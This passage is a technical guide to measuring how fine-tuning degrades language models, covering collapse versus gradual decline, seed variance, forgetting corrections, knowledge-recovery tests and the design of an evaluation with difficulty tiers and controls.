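| Collapse and partial recovery | 15 | 1 | 8 | 11 | 12 |

How the score changed during fine-tuning affects what to do next. If it fell steadily, stopping earlier would have limited the decline. A sudden drop is a reason to check the training data and settings around that point. If the model collapsed and was still recovering at the end, more training might have helped.

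With 20 prompts per checkpoint, only the fall to 1 would clearly stand out. The steady slide and the sudden drop never differ by more than two items, which could easily be chance. A small test repeated during training can therefore detect a temporary collapse, but it can't show whether a small decline was steady or sudden.

### Collapse within ten updates

In *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, Wang and colleagues followed nine training runs this closely. They trained three speech recognition models (Qwen3-ASR, MiMo-Audio and FireRed-LLM) on five Chinese dialects, using three learning rates for each model. Each model passes the output of a speech encoder to a language model, and they trained only the language model. Each run made one pass through 250,000 recordings in 391 updates, with no warm-up (a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start).

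The score was the character error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra characters divided by the length of the correct transcript. It can exceed 100% if the model writes many extra characters. The table shows how the error rate on the dialects changed.

| Learning rate | FireRed-LLM | Qwen3-ASR | MiMo-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | Steady improvement | Slightly worse at first, then improvement | Slightly worse at first, then improvement |
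| 0.0001 | Collapse, then recovery | Collapse, then recovery | Collapse, no recovery |
| 0.001 | Collapse, partial recovery at most | Collapse, partial recovery at most | Collapse, partial recovery at most |

The collapses came very early. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the worst early checkpoint came after update 3 for Qwen3-ASR, update 5 for FireRed-LLM and update 6 for MiMo-Audio. By update 10, Qwen3-ASR and FireRed-LLM were already recovering. A researcher who saved the first checkpoint after 50 updates would probably have seen those two models learning normally.

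At update 3, Qwen3-ASR transcribed unrelated recordings as loops of words such as "today" and "only". One eight-character sentence became 16 wrong characters, an error rate of 200%. That run later recovered, but at a learning rate of 0.001, the same model was still producing repetitive output at update 150, and its recognition never returned to the original model's level. Repetition in a single checkpoint doesn't show whether the damage will last.

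Evaluation loss barely reflected the early collapse, probably because it is computed on the correct transcript and doesn't require the model to generate text. At 0.001, the loss rose briefly and then fell, while recognition stayed poor. The final loss did separate good runs from bad ones, since at 0.001 it was more than twice as high as in the successful runs.

Wang and colleagues looked for the location of the damage by building hybrids that took some layers from the original model and the rest from an early checkpoint. Near the peak of a collapse, many hybrids performed badly, and the depth at which the layers were least compatible differed between models. The layers were more compatible by update 10. In the runs at 0.001, no particular group of original layers restored recognition.

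They also looked for a warning sign in the gradients, the directions in which each dialect's data pushed the weights. In successful runs, the data from the five dialects soon pushed the weights in largely separate directions with similar force. In failed runs, one or a few directions dominated for long periods, or the pattern kept changing. This check needs no test prompts, but the evidence for it comes from only nine runs.

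### Does the early collapse cause the later loss?

Wang and colleagues also tested the models on 1,683 recordings in standard Mandarin, which was not part of the training data. With a learning rate of 0.0001, Qwen3-ASR and FireRed-LLM ended up about as good at the dialects as with 0.00001, but worse at Mandarin. Their Mandarin errors rose sharply, then fell, but stayed above the original level. The early collapse may have done permanent harm.

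To test this, Wang and colleagues trained a second copy of each model with a gentler start. They left this copy unchanged for the first ten updates. They then applied the first copy's updates at one-eighth of their size and gradually replaced them with the second copy's own. After update 70, the second copy trained normally.

In both cases the copy avoided the sharp early rise in errors, but its Mandarin errors later climbed towards the same degraded level. The lasting loss can therefore happen without the early collapse. The original runs hid this because recovery from the collapse and slow forgetting happened at the same time and partly cancelled out, and opposite changes like these can keep a score flat.

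An ordinary learning-rate warm-up over the first 2% of training largely prevented FireRed-LLM's collapse at a rate of 0.0001 and reduced Qwen3-ASR's. At 0.00001, however, it made Qwen3-ASR's early losses on Mandarin larger. Final error rates were similar with and without warm-up.

These are speech recognition models, so the results may not carry over to models that answer questions in text. A transcript has to match a recording almost character by character, so a small disruption may do more visible harm. The learning rate of 0.001 was also high enough to ruin every model. Still, the experiment shows that a collapse can begin and end between two widely spaced checkpoints.

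### Slow and sudden loss under repeated editing

In the model-editing experiment by Gupta and colleagues, models declined slowly under ROME, and then a single edit disabled them. This raises the same question about cause, namely whether damage from the earlier edits had accumulated until one more edit was enough to disable the model.

To check, Gupta and colleagues applied each disabling edit to a fresh model as its first edit, and the model still broke. On average, these edits moved the weights of the edited layer about 400 times as far as normal edits did. The slow decline and the sudden collapse therefore had separate causes, which fits the fault that *Rebuilding ROME* later found in the method's code. The repaired method also preserved performance on ordinary tasks, although individual edits succeeded slightly less often.

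Accumulated damage seems to have mattered more with MEMIT, which spreads each edit over several layers. A 6-billion-parameter model collapsed after about 1,400 MEMIT edits, but the edit just before the collapse did not make a fresh model collapse. When Gupta and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts and limited how far the weights could move, the model declined only gradually. Without that limit, it degraded immediately.

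Abilities also failed at different times. When edited with MEMIT, the smaller GPT2-XL lost the ability to recognise paraphrases long before its general collapse. Someone who tested only paraphrases would have dated the collapse much too early.

### One run is one observation

As in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, changing only the random seed can produce a noticeably different model, and the size of the difference depends on the model and the task. Bui, Yao and Wang (2026), in *GRAIN*, fine-tuned four models with LoRA, using ten seeds for each combination of model and task. On the GSM8K word problems, the standard deviation between runs was below one point for every model. On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, it was 0.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model but 19 points for Mistral 7B, where some runs collapsed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random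 Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) used five seeds and found similar contrasts between tasks. The variances it reports correspond to a standard deviation of about 4.3 points on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and 0.3 on QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same.

Scores can also vary between seeds in large models. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek and repeated one recipe with three seeds, which scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. In the low-scoring run, 41% of responses lacked the answer line specified in the prompt, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two, so part of the gap may come from formatting. Every effect of data or recipe that they had measured from single runs was smaller than this 7.7-point range, and they withdrew five conclusions.

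They then calculated how many runs a fair comparison would need. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation σ, detecting a true difference Δ between two recipes with 90% power takes about

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ/Δ)²

runs of each recipe. With σ at 4.4 points, that is 11 runs each for a difference of 6.3 points and 40 for a difference of 3.2. The estimate of σ is itself very uncertain, since it comes from three runs. Its 95% interval goes from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

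Adding prompts doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. Suppose a model scores about 75% and σ, the standard deviation between runs, is 4.4 points. With 20 prompts, the standard error from the prompts alone is 9.7 points, and including the variation between runs raises it only to 10.6. With 1,000 prompts, including that variation raises the standard error from 1.4 points to 4.6, so nearly all of it comes from the training run. A researcher with 20 prompts would therefore gain more from adding prompts first, but one with 1,000 would gain more from training more models.

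A standard deviation also describes these results badly when most runs succeed and a few collapse. In *Below the Noise Floor*, Sumit, Ul Haque and Sadeque (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to pick the right software function for a request, from two to four candidates. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with recipes that also used a larger model's judgements. One of those recipes had an average accuracy of 57% over three runs, but two of them averaged about 85% and the third got 0.9%, or one item out of 111.

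In the failed run, the model wrote plausible reasoning, then a single Chinese character meaning "cut", and stopped without naming a function. In other collapsed runs, the model named functions but confused related ones, such as those for returning equipment and listing it. Across the eight recipes that Sumit and colleagues ran at least three times, 4 of 35 runs fell below 55%, but none of the six runs with ordinary fine-tuning did.

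Other recipes have produced the same pattern. In *Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?* (2026), one of eight runs of a LoRA variant scored 0.0% on a formatting task. The failure showed clearly in the training loss, which ended at 1.65 in that run and about 0.02 in the other seven. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained Llama 2 on data in which 40% of the labels were deliberately wrong. Of three runs with additional seeds, one was unharmed, one lost 11% and one collapsed completely.

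No single rate of collapse would fit all these fine-tuning cases, and even for one recipe, a few runs aren't enough to estimate the rate well. If one run goes well, the recipe could still fail up to 95% of the time, by the same calculation that gives the rule of three. After ten good runs in a row, that limit is still 26%. Version B is one collapsed run, which is compatible with any failure rate above about 5%. The researcher can be sure that something is wrong with version B without knowing whether the recipe usually causes collapse.

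### Items lost and items gained

An average can also hide changes in individual answers at a single checkpoint. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 256 medical questions and compared its answers on four unrelated tests before and after. The average accuracy rose by 0.05 percentage points, but 3.56% of the items went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right.

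They therefore also report retention, the share of originally correct answers that are still correct. In another experiment, they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model at five learning rates to identify the opinions expressed in Chinese texts. The last two columns show averages over the same four unrelated tests.

| Learning rate | Change on the new task, points | Change on other tasks, points | Retention on other tasks |
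|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | +12.0 | −0.1 | 97% |
| 0.0000003 | +3.3 | −0.7 | 95% |
| 0.000001 | +10.5 | −2.0 | 90% |
| 0.000003 | +9.7 | −3.0 | 82% |
| 0.00001 | −2.1 | −28.0 | 33% |

At 0.000003, the model got wrong 18% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, although its score fell by only 3 points. At 0.00001, it got most of those questions wrong and also got worse at the new task. These are final scores from separate runs, so they don't show whether the losses in the last row happened gradually or all at once.

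Some of the lost answers may never have been knowledge. On a multiple-choice test, a model can guess right before training and wrong afterwards. Harmon proposes a correction for this, based on the assumption that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the k options at random. Wrong answers then make up (k − 1)/k of all guesses, so a model with accuracy a has guessed right on a share

(1 − a)/(k − 1)

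of the items. To estimate how many items look forgotten by chance, Harmon multiplies the share of lucky guesses before training by the share of wrong answers after it:

F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

Corrected forgetting is the observed share of lost items minus this chance level, or zero if the difference is negative. The chance level for gains is the same, and gains are corrected in the same way.

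Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, and no answers change from wrong to right. Then 10% of answers have changed from right to wrong. The share of lucky guesses before training is 0.20/3, or 6.7%. Multiplying this by the 30% error rate after training gives 2%, so the corrected loss is 8 points. The paper gives "about 6%" for this example, which doesn't follow from its formula.

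The correction is probably too small in many cases. It assumes that a lucky guess is as likely to turn wrong as any other correct answer, but the model doesn't know the items it guessed on, and a new guess among four options is wrong 75% of the time. Consider a model that scores 80% on four-option items, including 6.7% that it guessed correctly, and doesn't change between tests. If it guesses again on the second test, 6.7% × 0.75, or 5%, of the items go from right to wrong. The formula removes only 1.3 points, leaving 3.7 points of apparent forgetting. If the model repeats its old guesses, no correction is needed.

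Free-form answers vary by chance too. A model that solves an item 70% of the time will get it right the first time and wrong the second in 21% of paired attempts. A researcher can measure all of this variation by running the unchanged base model twice and counting the items it "loses". The McNemar test already allows for such changes when testing whether losses outnumber gains.

Harmon applied the correction to almost 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public benchmarks.

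| Training | Items lost | Items gained |
|---|---|---|
| Further pre-training on code or mathematics | Low to moderate | Few |
| Instruction tuning | Low to moderate, most in culture and knowledge | Moderate, mostly in mathematics |
| Reasoning training from a base model | Low overall, more in culture and knowledge | Moderate to many, mostly in mathematics and logic |
| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, little data | Few | Few |
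| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, much data | Mixed | Mixed |

Larger models generally forgot less. Averaging a model's weights from before and after training, which some researchers recommend for reducing forgetting, did not reliably help. Overall, the losses were much smaller than earlier research on forgetting suggests. One possible reason is that Harmon tested models that developers had chosen to release, and developers rarely release models that collapsed.

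The exceptions were often problems with answer format. A version of Qwen2.5-Math showed a lot of forgetting in nearly every category, mainly because it followed the prompt poorly and sometimes produced random text in several languages. Some models trained heavily on code put their answers inside Python programs, or replied with a number when the test required an option's letter. Harmon warns that the results for such models depend heavily on how the software extracts the answer.

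### False forgetting from the best checkpoint

With many checkpoints, a researcher can ask how far each prompt has fallen from its best result. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, did this for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its own successful answers. For each prompt, the attained gain is the difference between the model's best success rate at any checkpoint and its rate at the start. The unrecovered loss is the difference between that best rate and the current one. Averaged over all prompts,

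change in accuracy = attained gain − unrecovered loss

An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 23.7% to 34.4% on competition mathematics. This net gain of 10.7 points consisted of an attained gain of 28.2 points minus an unrecovered loss of 17.5 points.

The best rate across checkpoints is hard to measure fairly because the highest measured rate is usually partly luck. Suppose training changes nothing, and a model solves a certain prompt half the time at each of ten checkpoints. If a researcher samples 20 answers per checkpoint, the measured rates will scatter around 50% with a standard error of 11 points, and the highest of the ten will be about 67% on average. The final checkpoint will then appear, on average, to have lost about 17 points from the peak, even though the model's ability has not changed.

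Sampling fewer answers makes the problem worse. Suppose the base model solves each of its 20 prompts 75% of the time and training has no effect. With one answer per prompt at each checkpoint, about five prompts will still look forgotten after ten checkpoints, because the model solved them at an earlier checkpoint and failed them at the last one.

Shen and colleagues correct for this by randomly splitting the 160 answers per prompt and checkpoint into two halves of 80. They use one half to pick the best checkpoint and the other to measure its success rate. The luck that made a checkpoint look best in the first half doesn't affect the second, so in the example the measured rate would average 50% and the false loss would disappear. They then swap the halves and average the two results. They repeat the split 100 times to reduce the noise from any one division.

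The method tends to underestimate forgetting. If the checkpoint chosen using the first half isn't truly the best, the rate measured on the second half will be below the true peak. A clearly positive loss is therefore good evidence that the model got worse on some prompts. On 500 mathematics problems from the training set, the corrected loss still grew as training went on, but it stayed small on the coding problems.

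Supervised experiments by Shen and colleagues suggest that the order of the training data contributes to such losses. The researchers collected successful answers from reinforcement learning and fine-tuned fresh models on them, either in the original order or shuffled. Shuffling reduced the unrecovered loss in all six settings, for example from 12.4 points to 4.3 for a Llama model on coding problems.

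A researcher with only one answer per prompt cannot split the answers to each prompt. The bias comes from choosing the peak after seeing the results, so the simplest protection is to choose which checkpoints to compare before looking at any scores.

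## Does a floor score mean the ability is gone?

Version B failed all 20 prompts, so its true accuracy on such prompts is probably below about 15%. We can't tell from this whether the weights still contain the ability. The model may be giving right answers in the wrong form, it may have lost access to knowledge that is still stored, or training may have erased the knowledge.

A better parser or a clearer instruction handles answers in the wrong form, a little retraining may restore lost access to knowledge, and erased knowledge has to be taught from scratch. A researcher can usually spot a wrong form by reading the replies. Lost access and erased knowledge are much harder to tell apart, because a model asked for someone's birthplace may name the wrong city in either case.

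Undamaged models also fail to recall much of what they store. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model usually got it right after reading the article's text up to the answer. They counted it as known only if the model usually gave correct answers to each of four questions about it, two of which tested the fact in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but, without step-by-step reasoning, could not recall 25–33% of them. The test for knowing is strict, since a fact doesn't count as known if the model fails even one of the four questions. Still, a wrong answer is weak evidence that the model hasn't stored the fact.

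A model can score at the floor after fine-tuning and still have the ability. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) gave small models known abilities, such as counting how often one letter occurs in a string, and then fine-tuned them to count a different letter. The old ability seemed to disappear, but removing a few weights or training for a few more steps often revived it. They concluded that fine-tuning had mostly put a thin "wrapper" around the old ability. These were toy tasks, and the fine-tuning used low learning rates, so heavier training may damage the ability more.

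### A recovery test on invented people

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "spurious forgetting" for cases where a model performs worse after training but still has the knowledge, which can be recovered. To know exactly what a model had learned, they invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They trained a model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 of these people, then on questions about them. Next, they trained it only on questions about 20,000 new people.

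Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 updates. At 48 questions per update, the model had seen only 7,200 new questions by then, which seems far too few to overwrite facts about so many people. The recovery test checks this in four steps:

1. Copy the model at some point in its training.
2. Divide the old people into two halves.
3. Train the copy on the questions about one half, going through them once.
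4. Test it on the questions about the other half.

The people's attributes are random, so learning that one person studied nursing gives no information about anyone else's major. The retraining can teach the model how to answer such questions again, but not the answers for the people in the test.

After this retraining, copies of the model saved during the first 150 updates answered nearly 100% of the test questions correctly, and a copy from the end of training on the new people answered 96% correctly. Nearly all of the apparent forgetting was therefore lost access to knowledge the model still had. The missing 4% may be erased knowledge or just imperfect recovery. The scoring can't explain the result, because Zheng and colleagues used a stricter rule after the retraining than before it. Before, they measured the probability of the answer's first token, and afterward they required the whole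 answer to match.

The retraining was brief compared with the original training, but it still used half of the old task. That is 150,000 questions even by the paper's lowest count of people, about twenty times as many as it took to cause the fall in score. A recovery test with a few dozen examples could easily fail even though this one succeeded.

Zheng and colleagues also found the sudden fall with other learning rates and a different optimizer, after between 200 and 6,000 updates, so it was not just instability at the start of training. When each new task covered only 20 or 200 people, the model forgot little.

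### A model that never knew

Unlike a list of random facts, most abilities can be learned from some examples and applied to others. Suppose the researcher retrains version B on 200 arithmetic problems and it then solves 14 of the 20 test prompts. The retraining may have restored its old skill or taught it arithmetic again.

The test therefore needs a control model that never had the ability and that gets the same retraining and the same test. If the control also gets 14 right, version B's recovery is not evidence that it kept the ability. If the control gets 1 right, version B must have kept something that the control lacks. Both models answer the same 20 prompts, so the exact McNemar test applies, and version B has to solve at least six prompts that the control fails for the difference to be significant. Retraining the base model as well shows how high a score to expect from a model that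 has lost nothing.

A suitable control can be hard to find. Zheng and colleagues ran their retraining on checkpoints from throughout pre-training, and the earliest are close to a model that never knew the biographies. If a published model has no early checkpoint available, a researcher can teach the base model some invented facts before the fine-tuning. The control is then a second copy of the base model that gets the same fine-tuning but never sees the invented facts. This method doesn't work for a broad skill such as arithmetic, because every usable base model already has it to some degree.

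### From zero to 62% without old data

Zheng and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on TRACE, a benchmark of eight tasks that a model learns one after another. The table shows test scores (in %) on four of the tasks after different stages of training.

| Last task trained | Stance in Chinese posts | Tone of central-bank texts | Meeting summaries | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion (4th) | 44.1 | 37.1 | 70.0 | not yet trained |
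| Science questions (5th) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 70.2 | 59.3 |
| Arithmetic (6th) | 41.8 | 62.4 | 65.2 | 24.5 |
| Text simplification (8th) | 45.9 | 56.4 | 70.2 | 23.9 |

After fine-tuning on science questions, the model scored exactly zero on both classification tasks. After fine-tuning on the next task, arithmetic, it was back to 42% and 62%. Arithmetic problems contain nothing about Chinese posts or central banks, so the knowledge can't have been erased.

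The zero scores seem to come from answers in the wrong format. Guessing among the permitted labels would have scored above zero, so the model had probably stopped answering with them, perhaps because it was answering in the style of the science questions.

Some losses may not reverse. In the last column, the science score fell from 59% to 24% after one more task and stayed there. We can't tell from these scores alone whether that knowledge was erased or only hidden.

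### Why recall can return by itself

In Wang and colleagues' speech-recognition experiments, performance collapsed and then recovered as training continued on the same data. Palit, Draye and colleagues produced a similar pattern for facts in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (2026) and worked out a cause.

They also used invented biographies, but split the possible answers into two halves. For example, half of the cities could be hometowns only for people in group A, and the other half only for people in group B. They trained a small Transformer (the standard language model architecture) on both groups, then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from group B's half. Recall of facts about group A fell to 53% after 30 updates, recovered to 93%, then slowly fell to 75%. The model saw no facts about group A during fine-tuning. When the new answers came from both halves, recall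 declined slowly to 94% without collapsing.

To explain the collapse, Palit and colleagues built a much simpler network that stores facts as pairs of a key (the question) and a value (the answer). The key of fact *i* is

k_i = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e_i

where μ is a part that all keys share, e_i is specific to the fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. The network turns each key into an internal state h, from which it reads the answer. While it learns the new facts, the state of an old fact *a* changes at a rate of approximately

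dh_a/dt = −α · δ̄

Here δ̄ is the error signal averaged over the new facts, where each fact's signal is the direction in which changing its internal state would raise its error fastest. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so they all move together. If the new answers are spread across the full set of answers, the individual signals largely cancel and δ̄ is small, but if they all come from one half, the signals reinforce each other and push the old facts strongly.

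Suppose cities are divided into two halves. A network has already learned that someone comes from Boston, and all the new people it learns about come from cities in the other half. It first learns to favour that half for everyone. For the person from Boston, a city from the other half now ranks above Boston, even though Boston still ranks above every other city in its own half.

The recovery comes from normalization, a standard step that rescales every internal state to the same length. If the shared push has length s and the fact-specific part of the state has length σ, the specific part makes up σ/√(s² + σ²) of the rescaled state. This is 71% when the two are equally long and 32% when the push is three times as long. A growing push therefore drowns out what is specific to each fact. Whether it keeps growing depends on the sign of

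σ · γ_shared − s · γ_specific

where γ_shared measures how strongly the shared direction favours the right answers to the new facts over the network's current predictions, and γ_specific measures the same for the fact-specific parts. At first, the specific parts of the new facts point to wrong answers, so γ_specific is negative, drowning them out reduces the error, and the push grows. Once the network has learned the individual new facts, γ_specific is positive and γ_shared is close to zero. The expression turns negative, the push shrinks, and the old facts become readable again.

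Each new fact also changes the old states slightly, and differently for each old fact. Nothing reverses these changes, so they accumulate and cause the slow erosion. In the simple network without normalization, nothing reversed the shared push either, and the collapse was permanent.

### Removing the shared push

If this explanation is right, removing the shared push should restore recall of the old facts. In the small Transformer, Palit and colleagues calculated the average change in the model's raw score for each possible answer across the old facts, and subtracted it. At the lowest point of the collapse, this raised recall from 53% to 99%. In a simplified Transformer without feed-forward layers, recall had fallen to 12%, but the correct answer still ranked first within its own half for 86% of the old facts.

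They then tested OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pre-trained language model, on 422 real facts, of which it recalled 87% before fine-tuning. In one experiment, they fine-tuned it on invented people with random attributes, and in another on real products and their manufacturers. The prompts varied too much to average over the old facts here, so they instead removed the largest component (the top singular direction) of the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix. As a control, they removed a random component of the same size. The table shows recall of the old facts.

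| New facts | Updates | As trained | Largest component removed | Random component removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% |

Recall collapsed and then partly recovered on its own when the new facts were about invented people, but it kept falling when they were about real products. Palit and colleagues suggest that the kind of product is a clue to the kind of manufacturer, so the shared push stays useful and training never removes it. They acknowledge that the two sets of new facts also differ in other ways and that they tested only one pre-trained model.

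The edit uses the original weights, so its result needs careful interpretation. Removing the whole change would bring back every old fact, even those that training had erased. The result is still informative because the removed component held only about 15% of the change, measured by its squared size. The edit also undid some of the new learning, lowering recall of the new facts from 100% to 66% in the model trained for 400 updates on real products. The unedited model had recalled 72% of the old facts when it first reached 66% on the new ones, so 17 points of the rise from 55% to 79% could also have come from stopping earlier, but the other seven could not.

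### Cheaper probes

Retraining and editing require access to the weights. A researcher can try several other tests first, and most of them only need new prompts.

| Probe | What a success suggests | Why it can fail although the knowledge is there |
|---|---|---|
| Looser answer format | The problem was the wrong form | The model may have lost access as well |
| Different prompt or more context | The usual prompt no longer gives access | The researcher may not find a wording that works |
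| Worked examples in the prompt | The model needed a reminder of the task or the format | Fine-tuning may have damaged its use of examples |
| Option likelihoods | The model still prefers the right answer to these alternatives | Fine-tuning may favour some of the wrong options |

Accepting answers in a looser format is the natural first step because it takes almost no effort. On TRACE, for example, a researcher could have checked whether the replies that produced the two zero scores expressed the right judgement in other words.

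Changing the prompt can also restore access. Palit and colleagues cite work by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) in which a different prompt brought back capabilities that a model seemed to have lost. Kotha and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning changes which task the model infers from a prompt, so that an old prompt triggers the newly trained behaviour. A good prompt for a fact is the text from which the model probably first learned it, as in the tests by Calderon and colleagues. Letting models reason before answering also helped in those tests, recovering 40–65% of the facts that the models had stored but could not recall directly. But a model can also use reasoning to work out or guess an answer it has not stored, so Calderon and colleagues did not allow reasoning when they tested whether a fact was stored.

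Testing a fine-tuned model only with worked examples in the prompt can hide an ability it still has. In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models on three sequences of tasks and tested them on four other tasks, with and without five examples in the prompt. In all 12 combinations of model and sequence, the average score fell further with the examples. After training on classification tasks, Llama 2 7B's score on HellaSwag fell from 58% to 47% without examples, and from 59% to 24% with them, which is about the level of guessing.

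The model in that case had not lost the ability, since it still scored 47% without examples. Jiang and colleagues also extracted a function vector, a pattern of internal activity that represents a task, from the original models. Adding it to the fine-tuned models raised HellaSwag scores by an average of 7.3 points in one set of tests. They reported the best result from five possible layers, which probably exaggerates the gain somewhat.

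With option likelihoods, the choice of wrong options strongly affects the score. In the simplified Transformer, the right answer was usually more likely than answers from its own half but less likely than answers from the half that fine-tuning favoured. A multiple-choice test on that model could therefore give a high or a low score depending on where the wrong options came from. Options unrelated to the fine-tuning data are better for detecting stored knowledge, and the score also has to be clearly above the guessing floor to count as evidence of it.

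Sampling many answers is a poor substitute for these probes. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers per question from three undamaged models. They trained a simple classifier on other questions to recognise right answers from the models' internal states. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

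### What a failed recovery leaves open

If a procedure recovers the knowledge and a control does not, that is strong evidence that the knowledge was still in the weights. A failed recovery is much weaker evidence that the knowledge was erased, because it shows only that one procedure, with a particular amount of data and learning rate, failed. In the experiment with real products, further fine-tuning never restored the old facts, but an edit to the weights restored many of them.

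A failed attempt to restore an ability by retraining is more informative if the researcher checks that the retraining can succeed. One way is to briefly fine-tune the base model to answer every prompt with "FALSE". This model will also score 0 of 20, but it has probably lost very little knowledge. If the retraining restores this model but doesn't improve version B, then version B has at least suffered a deeper kind of damage. If it restores neither, the retraining was too weak to be a useful test.

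Results can also differ between prompts. If version B solves 9 of the 20 prompts after retraining and the control solves none, version B had kept at least part of the ability. The 11 prompts it still fails may involve erased knowledge, knowledge that the retraining did not reach, or problems that the base model could not solve either. If version B still solves none of the 20, its accuracy after retraining could be as high as about 15%, the same limit as for its original score. The researcher can then report that the ability did not return after retraining on a stated number of examples, which is a narrower claim than saying it is gone.

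## Which evaluation design separates decline from collapse?

The design described here is meant to tell a declining model from a collapsed one, which takes more than a larger set of prompts. It uses paired items in three tiers of difficulty and reports usable answers and right answers separately. It also includes one continuous measure, several checkpoints and more than one training run. If the score reaches the floor, a recovery test follows. Two kinds of control check that the evaluation works.

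### Easy, medium and hard items

The evaluation uses easy, medium and hard items that all test the same ability and require the same form of answer. The base model almost never misses an easy item, and it solves about 80% of the medium items and 40% of the hard ones. A declining model starts missing mostly medium and hard items, while a collapsed model fails the easy ones too.

A test with only one tier can be badly misleading, because the same model can appear undamaged on one tier and collapsed on another. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, tested methods that make a model cheaper to run, including early exit, which skips a model's later layers. With one version of early exit, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model matched the full model's result on all 40 simple arithmetic problems, but its correct answers fell from 19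 to 6 out of 27 on harder mathematics and from 8 to 0 out of 13 on programming.

People are poor judges of what a model finds easy. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that the reasoning models of the time failed on trivialised versions of well-known puzzles, even when they could solve other problems that required the same logic. Wrong answer keys are another problem, because an easy item with a wrong key would make an undamaged model look damaged. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) revised items from fifteen popular benchmarks because errors in the keys were hiding real failures.

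The base model's own results are therefore a better guide. The researcher can run each candidate item ten times, keep those the model always solves, and check their answer keys by hand. Difficulty tiers based on another model's results may not fit. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, set the difficulty of some puzzles using one Qwen model. On the English cipher puzzles, that model solved 73% of the easy items, 55% of the medium ones and 22% of the hard ones. A DeepSeek model solved 93%, 91% and 49%, so it found the medium items almost as easy as the easy ones.

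A model that answers an item correctly ten times out of ten could still have a success rate as low as 74% on it. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) rechecked prompts that a model had earlier answered correctly on every attempt. In 269 of 1,275 checks (21%), at least one new answer was wrong. They interpret this as partial forgetting, but some of it is probably chance. If the model's success rate on a prompt stayed at 97%, 22% of checks with eight answers, their usual number, would include at least one wrong answer. The base model should therefore answer the chosen items again in the final comparison.

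### Separate counts and one continuous measure

For each tier, the researcher reports how many answers were usable and how many were right, then scores the same replies again more leniently to find right answers in the wrong form. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) sensibly treats the strict score as the result and uses the lenient one only to explain the failures.

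Reading answers leniently can change a score substantially. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) raised a model's GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6% by changing only the rule that extracts the answer. A looser parser can also lower a score. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026), a looser parser cut unreadable answers from 58.3% to 1.9% and raised overall accuracy from 85.7% to 90.2%. But average accuracy fell from 79.1% to 71.5% on claims that were true both before and after the researchers altered them, because the strict parser had been discarding wrong answers.

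The continuous measure is the reference answer's average log-probability per token after a fixed lead-in such as "Answer:". A finer measure can detect a decline that right-or-wrong scoring misses. On Kaplan's arithmetic problems, early exit changed none of the 40 results, but a judge model rated the written solutions 0.44 points lower on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.08 to 0.79). The perplexity of the model's own replies would be a poor substitute because repetitive text can have low perplexity. In one of Kaplan's pilot tests, a response that degenerated into a loop had a perplexity of 1.15, compared with 1.24 for the normal response.

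### Checkpoints, training runs and recovery

Shen and colleagues compare checkpoints prompt by prompt and total the falls and rises separately to catch losses that the model later recovers. A recovered loss adds to both totals but cancels out in the net change.

In the earlier example, where the model slides steadily from 15 correct answers out of 20 to 12, it loses the correct answer on three prompts and regains none. If it instead collapses to 1 and recovers to 12, it loses 14 and regains 11.

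Chance adds to both totals, so the researcher has to either compare them with totals from repeated runs of the base model or sample several answers per prompt.

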